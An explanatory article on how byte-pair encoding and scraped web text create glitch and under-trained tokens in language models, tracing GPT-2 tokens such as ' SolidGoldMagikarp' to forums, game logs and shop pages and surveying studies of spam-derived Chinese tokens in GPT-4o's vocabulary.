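# How scraped web text shapes rare tokens and causes anomalous behaviour in language models

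## Tokens, embeddings and scraped web text

Language models such as ChatGPT learn to write by training on enormous quantities of text, much of it copied from the web by automated programs. Some strings in that text later cause the models to malfunction. In early 2023, people who asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", including the leading space, got the answer "distribute". *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a 2023 post by Rumbelow and Watkins, two researchers on the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, described this fault and listed more than a hundred other strings on which ChatGPT or its relative GPT-3 stalled, substituted another word or produced insults. OpenAI, which made both models, appears to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023.

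SolidGoldMagikarp is an internet username. It was also a single unit of text in OpenAI's vocabulary at the time, like "the" or "house", which helps explain the fault.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word, or a string of characters or bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers build this list from a sample of text before they train the model, and the sample may not resemble the model's training text.

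The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, which used fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle unfamiliar names and compounds. The paper demonstrates the method on a tiny corpus in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times.

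At the start every word is a row of single characters followed by an end-of-word mark, written · below. The program counts each pair of neighbouring units across the corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, and counts again. The pair e–s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". So do s–t and t–·, while w–e occurs eight times and l–o seven. When pairs tie, the program takes the one it came to first. Ten rounds give these merges:

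| Round | Pair joined | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The vocabulary now has 21 entries: the eleven starting symbols and ten merged tokens. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. It splits "lowest", which is not in the corpus, into "low" and "est·". The method was attractive because it could build unknown words from known pieces.

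BPE chooses tokens only by how often strings occur, so gibberish that occurs often enough gets a token just as a common word does, even if all the occurrences are in one document. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, a survey of faulty tokens in openly available models, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the programming model StarCoder2 to a single document that repeated a run of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

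The method also never discards a token it has made. After ten rounds the toy corpus consists of "low·", "low e r ·", "newest·" and "wi d est·". Half of the merged tokens, "es", "est", "lo", "ne" and "new", are still in the vocabulary but no longer occur in the corpus that produced them. In a large corpus, many such fragments still occur in other words, as "est" does in "estate", but some do not. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which went unused because every instance in their text became part of "safeguard". They treated it as a curiosity that never came up in testing and was easy to fix. Land and Bartolo found " TheNitrome", a leftover from the username " TheNitromeFan", in the vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019.

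For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues changed BPE in two ways, which they described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. First, they ran it on bytes, which have only 256 possible values, because starting from all Unicode characters would have used more than 130,000 vocabulary entries before the first merge. Second, they prevented merges between different categories of character, because they had noticed that "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" were each taking up an entry. They made an exception for spaces, so many GPT-2 tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", begin with one. The final vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and GPT-3 uses the same one.

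### Embeddings, output vectors and training

A model computes with numbers, so when it reads a token, it represents the token with a list of numbers (a vector) called an embedding. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. The numbers start out random and change during training, and the embeddings of tokens with related meanings tend to end up close together. The embeddings can be pictured as a cloud of points whose centre, the centroid, is the average of them all.

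When the model writes, it condenses the text so far into a single vector, h, and compares h with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. This gives token i a score s(i), which a standard formula turns into a probability:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(V))]

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of only two numbers. If h is (2, 1) and the output vectors are (1, 1) for "mat", (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "reception", the scores are 3, 1 and −3. The probabilities are then about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. In GPT-2 one list of vectors serves both for reading and for writing, an arrangement that engineers call tied embeddings. GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, keeps two separate lists.

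Language models are trained to predict the next token. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, describes the whole task as predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The training program runs the model on a passage and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make that token more probable and the others less, and repeats this over the entire corpus. No one supplies definitions, so everything a token's vectors encode comes from the text that surrounded the token in training.

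Land and Bartolo point out that each training step lowers the output scores of all the tokens that did not come next, including tokens that never appear in the training text. In models that keep separate lists of input and output embeddings, a token's input embedding changes only when the token is in the passage, apart from a general shrinking towards zero that some developers apply. The model therefore learns firmly not to write a token that never appears, while that token's input embedding stays more or less meaningless.

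### The text itself

GPT-2 was trained on WebText, a corpus of web pages linked from Reddit. Radford and colleagues collected every outbound link on the site that had earned at least 3 karma, the score that other users' votes give to a post. They took this as a rough sign that someone had found the link interesting, educational or funny. They left out links from after December 2017 and all of Wikipedia. After they removed duplicates and did some cleaning, the 45 million links yielded slightly more than 8 million documents. WebText consists of the linked pages, not the Reddit threads where users posted the links.

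The obvious alternative was Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation's public archive of the web. Radford and colleagues decided against it because an earlier team had complained that the content of many documents was "mostly unintelligible", and they saw the same problem in their own first experiments. Most later developers have used the archive anyway and filtered it. The companies that train on it include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, according to a November 2025 investigation in The Atlantic, as recounted in *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* on the trade site PPC Land.

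Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts for a single two-week crawl. The compressed files of web server responses take up 84.78 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The plain text files that Common Crawl extracts from them, called WET files, take up 5.84 tebibytes, or about 7% as much space.

The material removed in between is mostly HTML, the code that defines a page's layout. An online shop's page may contain two paragraphs about a pair of shoes, surrounded by menus, tracking scripts, hidden fields for stock and delivery, and links to forty other shoes. An extractor is a program that uses rules of thumb and is meant to keep the paragraphs and drop the rest. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes how one extractor, jusText, splits a page into blocks and classifies each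 by its length, density of links and share of very common words. Radford and colleagues used two others, Dragnet and Newspaper, for WebText. Several well-known open corpora, such as C4 and Dolma, used the WET files instead.

Cleaning scraped web text with rules of thumb leaves some junk behind, which can end up in a model's vocabulary. GPT-2 has tokens such as "inventoryQuantity", which looks like a field name from a shop's database. In Yi 9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, Land and Bartolo found the tokens "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by n, and some processing step probably removed the backslash and left the n attached to the next word, often enough for BPE to merge them.

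The harm that residue does to a model's general performance is easier to measure. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports an average benchmark score of 40.57% after training on WET text, against 44.02% to 44.74% with three dedicated extractors. But benchmarks consist of ordinary questions, so a model could do well on all of them and still malfunction when given a username.

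For rare strings, the disagreement between extractors probably matters more than their average quality. Li and colleagues ran three extractors over the same raw pages and applied the same filters to each result. Of the pages that survived filtering with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. One extractor, jusText, generally deletes tables, while another, resiliparse, keeps them as text with spaces between the columns. A string that appears mostly in tables, such as a name on a leaderboard, could therefore be common in one corpus and missing from another built from the same web pages. If developers built a tokenizer from the first corpus and trained a model on the second, the string would have a token that the model was never trained on.

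### Glitch tokens, under-trained tokens and drift

"Glitch token" describes a token's behaviour and "under-trained token" its training history, though the terms are often used as synonyms. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, a page on the forum where Rumbelow and Watkins published, defines glitch tokens as tokens that "cause anomalous output". An under-trained token is one that occurred rarely or never in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear signs of no occurrences at all, and they use "glitch token" for the whole under-trained class. Many tokens fit both descriptions, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, but there are clear cases of each without the other.

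Cohere's Command R model has over 1,400 emoji tokens that its developers added by hand. Land and Bartolo found that the tokenizer never produces these tokens from any text, so they cause no trouble even though all of them are clearly untrained.

The token "bsite" is the opposite case. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT returned "website", and it turned "ignty" into "sovereignty". These outputs are wrong, but they show that the model had learned quite well where the fragments belong, though not how to produce them alone. Rumbelow and Watkins classed 241 of their 374 problem tokens as "merely confused" and about 133 as "truly weird".

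Either label can apply to a string in one model and not in another. GPT-2, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 share one vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo's tests confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained only in GPT-J and Phi-2. They attribute this to those two models having trained on text less like whatever text the tokenizer's builders had used.

Some tokens appear in the training text, but only rarely. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post checked GPT-2's vocabulary against OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, and found 99 tokens that never occur in it. The count is approximate because OpenWebText is only a stand-in for the text OpenAI used. The username " petertodd", which produced some of the strangest responses, does occur in OpenWebText, but very rarely. A few occurrences are enough for the model to learn something about a token, and what it learns depends on the pages where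 the token appeared.

Semantic drift is the gap between what a string means to people and what a model associates with it because of the pages on which it was scraped. Suppose a surname appears in a scrape only on one forum, where angry customers accuse a builder of fraud. His neighbours associate the name with him and his family, but the model will associate it with lawsuits and stolen deposits. Sentiment drift is the same gap in emotional tone, as when the model continues a neutral name with hostile text. Linguists use "semantic drift" to mean a change in a word's meaning over time, as when English "nice" moved from "foolish" to "pleasant". The builder's name keeps its meaning, and the gap arises because the scrape contains an unrepresentative sample of the name's uses.

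Scraped web text can lead to anomalies in three ways. First, a string may enter the vocabulary but be missing from the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this as a "possible, partial" explanation for the tokens they studied. Second, a string may occur in training but only on a few unusual pages, so that the model learns its meaning and tone from those pages. Third, a string may occur so often, through copied pages or long runs of one character, that the model learns the repetition itself. More than one of these can apply to the same string. For example, a username repeated often enough to get its own token may be the kind of text that a later filter removes from the training text.

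## How forum posts, game logs and shop pages became GPT-2 tokens

SolidGoldMagikarp was a member of r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count towards infinity, posting the next number in each comment. Soon after Rumbelow and Watkins published their list, a reader of their first post found the name in the code of a program that updates the forum's leaderboard, the "Hall of Counters". The same code lists TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida, and all these names are GPT-2 tokens. So is " davidjl", apparently the start of davidjl123, the name at the top of the leaderboard. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, credits davidjl123 with 163,477 posts in the forum, but says only that the token "might refer" to this user. A counting comment is little more than a username and a number, so usernames make up much of the text on these pages.

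No one outside OpenAI knows how these names reached the tokenizer. The linked pages that made up WebText could have included other Reddit threads or the leaderboard code. One reader took the space at the start of " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a sign that the name came from pages laid out for people to read. In the leaderboard code, no space separates the names from the vertical bars next to them.

There is better evidence about TPPStreamerBot, a Reddit bot that kept a running log of chat messages from Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that viewers played by typing commands. The bot's maker, who joined the discussion under the first post, had once typed an unrelated username into TalkToTransformer, a public demonstration of GPT-2. The output contained the bot's name and text in the format of its updates, so GPT-2 had almost certainly trained on some of that log. SolidGoldMagikarp was active in the same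 community, so his name may have come from there as well as from the counting threads.

### Saved games, crash logs and fan pages

Several other groups of tokens come from video games. The strangest are from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game in which players collect and upgrade monsters. " Leilan" and "TAMADRA" are characters in it, "Mechdragon" and "Skydragon" are series of dragons, and 龍喚士 means "dragon caller". The tokens "aterasu" and "uyomi" are the ends of Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi, the Japanese sun and moon deities, who also appear in the game. サーティワン, which means "thirty-one", is also from the game. The ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins, which advertises 31 flavours, once sponsored a dungeon in the game, and the names of seven things in it began with サーティワン.

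Most attributions of this kind rely on someone recognising a string, but there is direct evidence for Puzzle & Dragons. The blogger nostalgebraist found garbled dumps of mixed English and Japanese text about the game in the public part of OpenAI's corpus. The dumps came from a fan wiki.

By Rumbelow and Watkins's count, ten tokens come from Kerbal Space Program, a game about building and flying rockets. Three of them, "srfN", "istg" and "sqor", appear together in a saved game that a player uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub to document a docking fault. Others, such as " guiActiveUnfocused" and " externalToEVAOnly", are names of object properties (an EVA is a spacewalk). A saved game repeats such names for one rocket part after another, so a single file can contain many copies.

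Program logs are just as repetitive. "PsyNetMessage" comes from the logs of Rocket League, a car-football game, and a single log line can contain the string twice. "ForgeModLoader" and "MpServer" appear in Minecraft logs. Minecraft players install modifications, or mods, that often crash, and then paste the logs into forums to ask for help.

Rumbelow and Watkins found many of these sources by typing the strings into search engines. A match shows that a string exists somewhere online, but not that OpenAI scraped that page. In September 2024, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor Lao Mein searched more systematically for the *Glitch Token Catalog*, counting how many of the 20,610 archive files in OpenWebText, the public imitation of GPT-2's training text, contained each token. Each file contains many web pages. Lao Mein also prompted GPT-2 with the strings, hoping it would reproduce the text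 around them.

The counts were very uneven across files. "UCHIJ" occurs in only five files, but one of them contains 340 copies. It is always part of "UCHIJAAAA", a code in Minecraft crash logs in which each letter stands for a stage in loading a mod. The token "@#&" represents swearing, as in comic strips, in 24 of the 25 files where it occurs, and each of those files contains at most four copies. The remaining file contains 3,299, from a script for a Minecraft mod called ComputerCraft.

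The search also corrected some earlier guesses. "EngineDebug" had seemed to be a cheat command in Extreme Paintbrawl 4, but Lao Mein found it within "UnityEngineDebugBin" in an error log from another game, RimWorld. For "cffffcc", Rumbelow and Watkins had found only two oddly named YouTube playlists. GPT-2 nearly always followed it with "00", which completes a code for yellow text in World of Warcraft. The full token does not occur in OpenWebText, but its first five letters appear in 156 files, many of which contain chat and auction listings scraped from that game.

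### Shop fields and page buttons

"BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the code behind an online shop. Rumbelow and Watkins found it in the HTML of a page selling a dress, near "isSpecialOrderable", "quickShipAvailable" and "inventoryQuantity". One of their readers identified the shop as David's Bridal, an American wedding-clothes chain. Customers never see these fields, which a program uses to check whether it can offer the item.

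Some of this code remained after text extraction. Another shop field, "catentry", occurs in four OpenWebText files, including 194 times in one and 180 times in another. If the tokenizer's text contained a few thousand product pages from one retailer, field names could easily appear more often than ordinary English words.

Visible buttons and links can also turn into odd strings. On academic journal websites, the links "View large" and "Download slide" appear side by side under figures. The space between them was lost at some point, which produced the token "largeDownload". The token "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" seems to have formed the same way. It divides into six commands (raw, download, clone, embed, report and print) like those a text-sharing site puts above each post. Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer whose username is a GPT-2 token, guessed more generally that many of the strings were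 interface elements or markup that better cleaning later removed. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on how the strings look.

### Strings inside other strings

Many of these tokens contain other odd tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, sorted them into families and used brackets to show the nesting:

- Solid[GoldMagikarp]
- [ The[Nitrome]]Fan
- Buyable[Inst[[oreAnd]Online]]
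- [[ externalTo]EVA]Only
- [rawdownload][clone[embed[reportprint]]]
- pet[ertodd]

Every bracket marks an earlier BPE merge. To build the button string, the program joined "report" and "print", then added "embed" and then "clone" in front. It also joined "raw" and "download", then merged the two halves. All the intermediate strings stayed in the vocabulary. BPE chooses merges by frequency rather than meaning, so "InstoreAndOnline" splits into "Inst" and "oreAndOnline".

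GPT-2 numbers its merged tokens in the order in which BPE made them. BPE merges frequent pairs first, so the numbers give some information about the text the tokenizer was trained on, which OpenAI never released. "reportprint" is number 30,897 and "embedreportprint" is 30,898. No other merge came between them, so the two strings must have been about equally common, which suggests that "reportprint" hardly ever occurred without "embed" in front of it. " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" are also consecutive, at 42,089 and 42,090.

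The token "oreAnd" is number 40,219 and "oreAndOnline" is number 40,240. The gap suggests that "oreAnd" also appeared outside "oreAndOnline". Lao Mein found it elsewhere in OpenWebText, in function names like "IgnoreAndReturn".

The gap is much wider between "GoldMagikarp" (42,202) and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43,453). A simple explanation is that the username sometimes appeared without a space in front. Those copies would have counted towards "GoldMagikarp" but not towards the longer token, which begins with a space. Lao Mein suggested instead that the tokenizer had processed only some of the user's posts when it made the shorter token, but BPE counts pairs over its whole sample, not post by post.

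A token's neighbours in the numbering can also help identify its source. Rumbelow and Watkins attributed "natureconservancy" to the Nature Conservancy of Canada because its web address contains that string, while its American counterpart uses nature.org. Lao Mein noticed that the token's number, 41,380, is only two away from that of "assetsadobe". GPT-2 always continued "assetsadobe" with the same text, and a search for that text led to the American site, so both tokens probably came from there. The evidence is indirect, though, since "assetsadobe" does not occur in OpenWebText.

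### The "ÃÂ" tokens

One family of tokens consists entirely of alternating Ã and Â. Lao Mein lists tokens of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 characters. Two separate kinds of doubling produced them, one in the web pages and one in BPE.

The first comes from reading text in the wrong encoding. Computers store text as bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one byte for a plain English letter and two for an accented letter. Latin-1, an older encoding, uses one byte for every character, so a program that reads UTF-8 text as Latin-1 turns each two-byte character into two characters.

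Take a non-breaking space, which web pages use to keep two words on the same line. UTF-8 stores it as two bytes, written C2 and A0 in hexadecimal (base-16) notation. Latin-1 reads C2 as Â and A0 as a non-breaking space, so a stray Â appears on the page. If the program then saves the page as UTF-8, Â becomes C3 82 and the space becomes C2 A0 again. At the next misreading C3 turns into Ã, 82 into an invisible control character, C2 into Â and A0 into a space. The number of characters doubles each time:

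| Misreadings | Total characters | Visible letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 2 | Â |
| 2 | 4 | ÃÂ |
| 3 | 8 | ÃÂÃÂ |
| 4 | 16 | ÃÂÃÂÃÂÃÂ |

Nineteen misreadings turn a single space into 262,144 visible letters. Lao Mein found a similar amount of this text, some 200,000 characters, on one page in OpenWebText. All the long runs came from old comments on the Internet Archive's website. The runs contained no hidden characters, so some program must have deleted the control characters along the way.

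The second doubling happened when OpenAI built the vocabulary. BPE joins Ã and Â into one unit, which turns a run of 64 letters into a row of 32 identical units. The most frequent pair in that row is the unit followed by itself, so BPE joins those pairs and then keeps joining pairs of the result. Each merge halves the number of units, and the doubling stops when other pairs in the corpus are more frequent.

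Lao Mein counted 9,468 separate copies of the 64-character token in OpenWebText, over 600,000 characters in all. This gives a rough idea of how often a string had to occur to be added late to the vocabulary. The 64-character token is number 35,496, and there is no 128-character version. If the tokenizer's training text contained the same pages, the tokens added after number 35,496 came from pairs that occurred roughly 9,000 to 19,000 times.

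One of these later tokens is "EStreamFrame", number 43,177, which Lao Mein traced to a programming library for the game shop Steam. It does not occur in OpenWebText. Either OpenWebText lacks many pages that were in GPT-2's training text, or OpenAI built the tokenizer from different text.

"ÛÛ" also comes from text decoded with the wrong encoding. People who distribute pirated games often decorate the description files with pictures made of solid blocks. The byte for a solid block in the old DOS encoding is DB, which is Û in Latin-1. Lao Mein found the token in three OpenWebText files, in game descriptions from torrent sites.

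### Fragments of ordinary words

Not every odd token comes from an odd page. " practition" puzzled Rumbelow and Watkins because it is not a word, yet it has its own token. Lao Mein looked up several such fragments in OpenWebText together with the full words:

| Token | Number in GPT-2 | Files containing it, of 20,610 |
|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 17,629 | 13 |
| " practitioners" | 24,068 | 14,646 |
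| " practitioner" | 32,110 | 9,942 |
| "ortunately" | 4,690 | 14 |
| "fortunately" | 6,668 | 4,329 |
| "Fortunately" | 31,276 | 15,667 |
| " volunte" | 7,105 | 34 |
| " volunteers" | 11,661 | 20,284 |
| " volunteer" | 13,904 | 20,037 |

The token " practition" is a leftover, like "safeguar". It was common until merge 24,068 joined it to "ers" and merge 32,110 joined it to "er". Together, these merges covered nearly every occurrence.

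BPE joins whatever units already exist, so it does not need to add one letter at a time. This answers a reader who objected that the explanation could not be complete because " behavi" is a token and " behavio" is not. The token " behavi" (number 6,598) was also added after " behavior" (4,069), so it cannot have been a step towards the American spelling. It was probably a step towards " behaviour" (9,172).

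The few remaining uses of " practition" are mostly misspellings, rare forms such as "practitioning", and words split by a line break. The misspelling "practitionerr" splits into " practition" and "err", not into " practitioner" and "r" as Lao Mein expected. The merge for "err", number 8,056, comes long before the one for " practitioner", so the letters "er" are already part of "err" when the tokenizer reaches the later merge.

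When Lao Mein tried the fragments " practition" and "ortunately" in GPT-2, both behaved like glitch tokens. Fragments that occurred in more files, such as " volunte" and " behavi", mostly did not. Lao Mein put the limit at about 15 files. This is a rough observation from a few fragments and one model family, but it suggests that a string can appear in the training data and still behave like a glitch token.

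OpenAI's later tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o also contain " practition" and both full words. Lao Mein expected the fragment to cause no trouble in those models, because a larger training text contains more misspellings and broken lines from which a model can learn it.

### Disputed and unknown origins

The tokens " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" are the usernames of Peter Todd and Greg Maxwell, two Bitcoin developers. No one has established how the tokens got into the vocabulary. In a comment on the first post, Maxwell wrote that both men had been targets of paid harassment campaigns on Reddit. He suggested that OpenAI may have built the tokenizer from text that included this spam, then removed the spam from the training text, leaving the model with few or no examples of the two tokens to learn from.

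Another commenter thought it very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI had specifically filtered out these two people. The GPT-2 paper mentions no such filter, and GPT-2 was a minor project at the time. ChatGPT could also explain who Peter Todd and Gregory Maxwell were. Maxwell replied that the removal need not have been aimed at them. A filter against repetitive text would have had the same effect, as would deletions by Reddit, which had removed many comments about him.

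The commenter found this version more plausible but still saw little evidence for it. The theory requires one body of text for the tokenizer and another for training, and the GPT-2 paper describes only one. The username "gmaxwell" also appears on many other websites. Reddit's deletions and a spam filter would not have affected those appearances.

ChatGPT learned about the two men, but this is weak evidence against Maxwell's theory. The token " gmaxwell" is different from the tokens in "Greg Maxwell", so a model can learn a lot about the person and very little about the username. The lack of a second corpus is a more serious objection, but it applies equally to any theory in which text disappeared between building the tokenizer and training the model. The absence of "EStreamFrame" from OpenWebText at least fits such a theory. The commenter did agree with Maxwell that the two names probably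 had a common cause.

The Japanese token ーン has several possible sources. Rumbelow and Watkins searched for images of it and found Mejiro McQueen, a character from a series about racehorses in the form of girls. Lao Mein found the token in 635 OpenWebText files, often at the end of words borrowed from English, such as the Japanese for "blockchain". But GPT-2 mostly continued it with text about Puzzle & Dragons, so Lao Mein's best guess is that it belongs with the other tokens from that game.

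The token "?????-?????-" has no known source. Search engines are of little use for a string of punctuation, and the token never occurs in OpenWebText. The shorter token "?????-" appears there three times, apparently in faulty copies of embedded tweets. Lao Mein found the original of one of these tweets, which was in Hindi. A program may have replaced characters it could not display with question marks, but no one has found a page with enough of them to explain the longer token.

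## Spam in the Chinese vocabulary of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, called o200k, designed partly to encode languages other than English in fewer tokens. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) cites an OpenAI example in which a Hindi text shrank from 90 tokens to 31. BPE needs plenty of text in each language to find tokens that shorten it this way, and much of the Chinese text OpenAI used was spam.

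Within days Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, posted a list of the longest Chinese tokens on GitHub. Most of them came from spam and pornography websites, according to the AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography*. The longest has more than ten characters and advertises free pornographic videos. In an MIT Technology Review article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, experts blamed poor data cleaning. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. The article, which Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* also quotes, describes the spam as a fault in the tokenizer's data, which does not establish whether GPT-4o itself trained on the spam.

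Tokenizers usually cut text at spaces before merging, so an English advertising slogan cannot become a single token. Chinese has no spaces between words, so BPE can merge a whole slogan into one token if it occurs often enough. Spam pages repeat their slogans many times. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a news page that contained the name of one lottery game 67 times. The page was in mC4, a public multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, and had spam at the top and bottom with ordinary content in between.

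### Which tokens are polluted

Zhang and colleagues call a Chinese token polluted if its content is "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" by the standards of mainstream Chinese linguistics. They sorted the polluted tokens in o200k into five classes. The shares below are out of more than 1,600 "long" Chinese tokens, those with at least three characters.

| Class | Example in translation | Tokens | Share |
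|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | "everyday lottery" | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | "green grass" | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | "watch online" | 47 | 2.8% |
| Anomalous | "leave something for the master" | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | "legend private server" | 14 | 0.8% |
| All five | | 773 | 46.6% |

Twelve native speakers labelled the tokens, six of them experts with doctorates and six undergraduates. A token's literal meaning often did not show whether it was polluted. "Green grass", for instance, is the name of pornographic software. When the labellers were unsure, they searched Google for the exact string in a private browser window and counted the token as polluted if at least three of the first five results were adult or gambling sites. They were also told that no label was absolutely correct. The boundaries are therefore loose, and "watch online" counts as polluted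 although legitimate video sites use it too. But gambling and adult content, which are less ambiguous, account for 678 of the 773 tokens.

The published abstract of *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* puts the share of pornography and gambling among long tokens at more than 23%, while the preprint puts it at more than 40%. The preprint's counts support the higher figure. The lower figure may come from a larger set of 3,920 labelled tokens, of which 912 (23.3%) belong to one of the five classes. That set must include shorter tokens.

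To check other vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues trained a Chinese language model to apply the same labels using search results. The model labelled 48 tokens as polluted in Alibaba's Qwen models, 17 in DeepSeek-V3 and none in GPT-4. Some of these labels are doubtful, since the model also flagged phrases such as "sexual disease" and "play game". GPT-4's zero is weak evidence of cleaner text, because its vocabulary had very few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Meta's Llama 3, which extends that vocabulary, has only about a hundred by the paper's figures.

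### Explaining and repeating the tokens

Zhang and colleagues then asked OpenAI's models to explain each token and to repeat it. DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations, and a repetition counted only if every character matched. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Explains ordinary tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats ordinary tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
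| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |

GPT-4-turbo uses the older vocabulary, which splits each spam phrase into several smaller tokens. It repeated every phrase correctly, so the phrases are not hard to copy in themselves, and the newer models' trouble probably comes from encoding each phrase as a single token. GPT-4-turbo's score for explaining the phrases also dropped on the polluted tokens, by 14 points, so some of GPT-4o's 44-point drop is probably due to obscure slang and brand names.

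### Estimating the training text from the vocabulary

The order of BPE merges, which helped to trace some of GPT-2's odd tokens, also gives an idea of how much of a tokenizer's text was in each language. Suppose the text is a mixture of English and Chinese, and x is the Chinese share. Pair A occurs 1,000 times per million characters of English, pair B 3,000 times per million characters of Chinese, and pair C 200 times per million characters of English. Neither A nor C occurs in Chinese, and B does not occur in English. If BPE merged A before B, then A was at least as frequent in the mixture:

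1,000 × (1 − x) ≥ 3,000 × x

so x is at most 25%. If it merged B before C, then 3,000 × x ≥ 200 × (1 − x), and x is at least 6.25%. Every further merge adds another constraint. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used BPE vocabularies in this way to estimate the proportions of different sources in a tokenizer's text.

Zhang and colleagues wanted the frequency of individual phrases, which that method does not give. They relied on Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. After training tokenizers on four open corpora, they counted how often each token occurred and fitted curves of the form

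F(i) = a × i^b

where F(i) is the frequency of token number i, and b is negative because later tokens are rarer. One curve ran through the middle of the data, and two others marked the upper and lower limits. BPE also sets limits of its own: a token cannot be more frequent than its rarest part, or less frequent than the most common longer token that contains it.

To test the method, they mixed Chinese pages into each corpus and checked whether the real frequencies of the polluted tokens fell between limits taken from another corpus. In most combinations, over 96% of the frequencies did, but only 60% to 69% did when they estimated Dolma from the other three corpora. On mC4, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while a direct count gave 2.14%. This is accurate enough for a rough overall figure, but the estimates for separate classes were less reliable.

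Their best-known estimate is based on the name of a Japanese adult film actor, which is token number 185,946 in o200k. Its position implies that the name made up about 0.000085% of the Chinese text. The name makes up about 0.017% of the text on web pages that contain it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimated share of 0.5% for such pages in the Chinese text. Zhang and colleagues then mixed pages of this kind into the Pile, an open corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token number 181,497, close to its position in o200k, and three fragments of it were also close to their o200k positions.

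This check is indirect because the added pages were 0.5% of the whole Pile, which is mostly English, while the estimate was for the Chinese part alone. The paper also claims that the name appeared about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". But that greeting is token number 188,633, and two tokens with such close numbers must have had similar counts. The factor of 2.6 probably comes from the paper's formula, which weights each token by its size in bytes, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

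Zhang and colleagues call their result speculation because they cannot see OpenAI's data. Even a correct estimate would apply to GPT-4o's training text only if OpenAI had built the tokenizer from the same mixture of text.

### Spam in the source corpora

Corpora that anyone can download are easier to check. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, examined eleven of them and six crawls from Common Crawl. They trained a BPE tokenizer on a small sample of each corpus and counted the resulting tokens. A language model, again using search results, then put each token into one of the five classes or marked it as normal. Its labels matched those of experts on 97.3% of test tokens. Compared with a full count, using a 0.25% sample recovered 77% of the tokens, estimated the classes with a relative error of about 4% and was 148 times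 faster.

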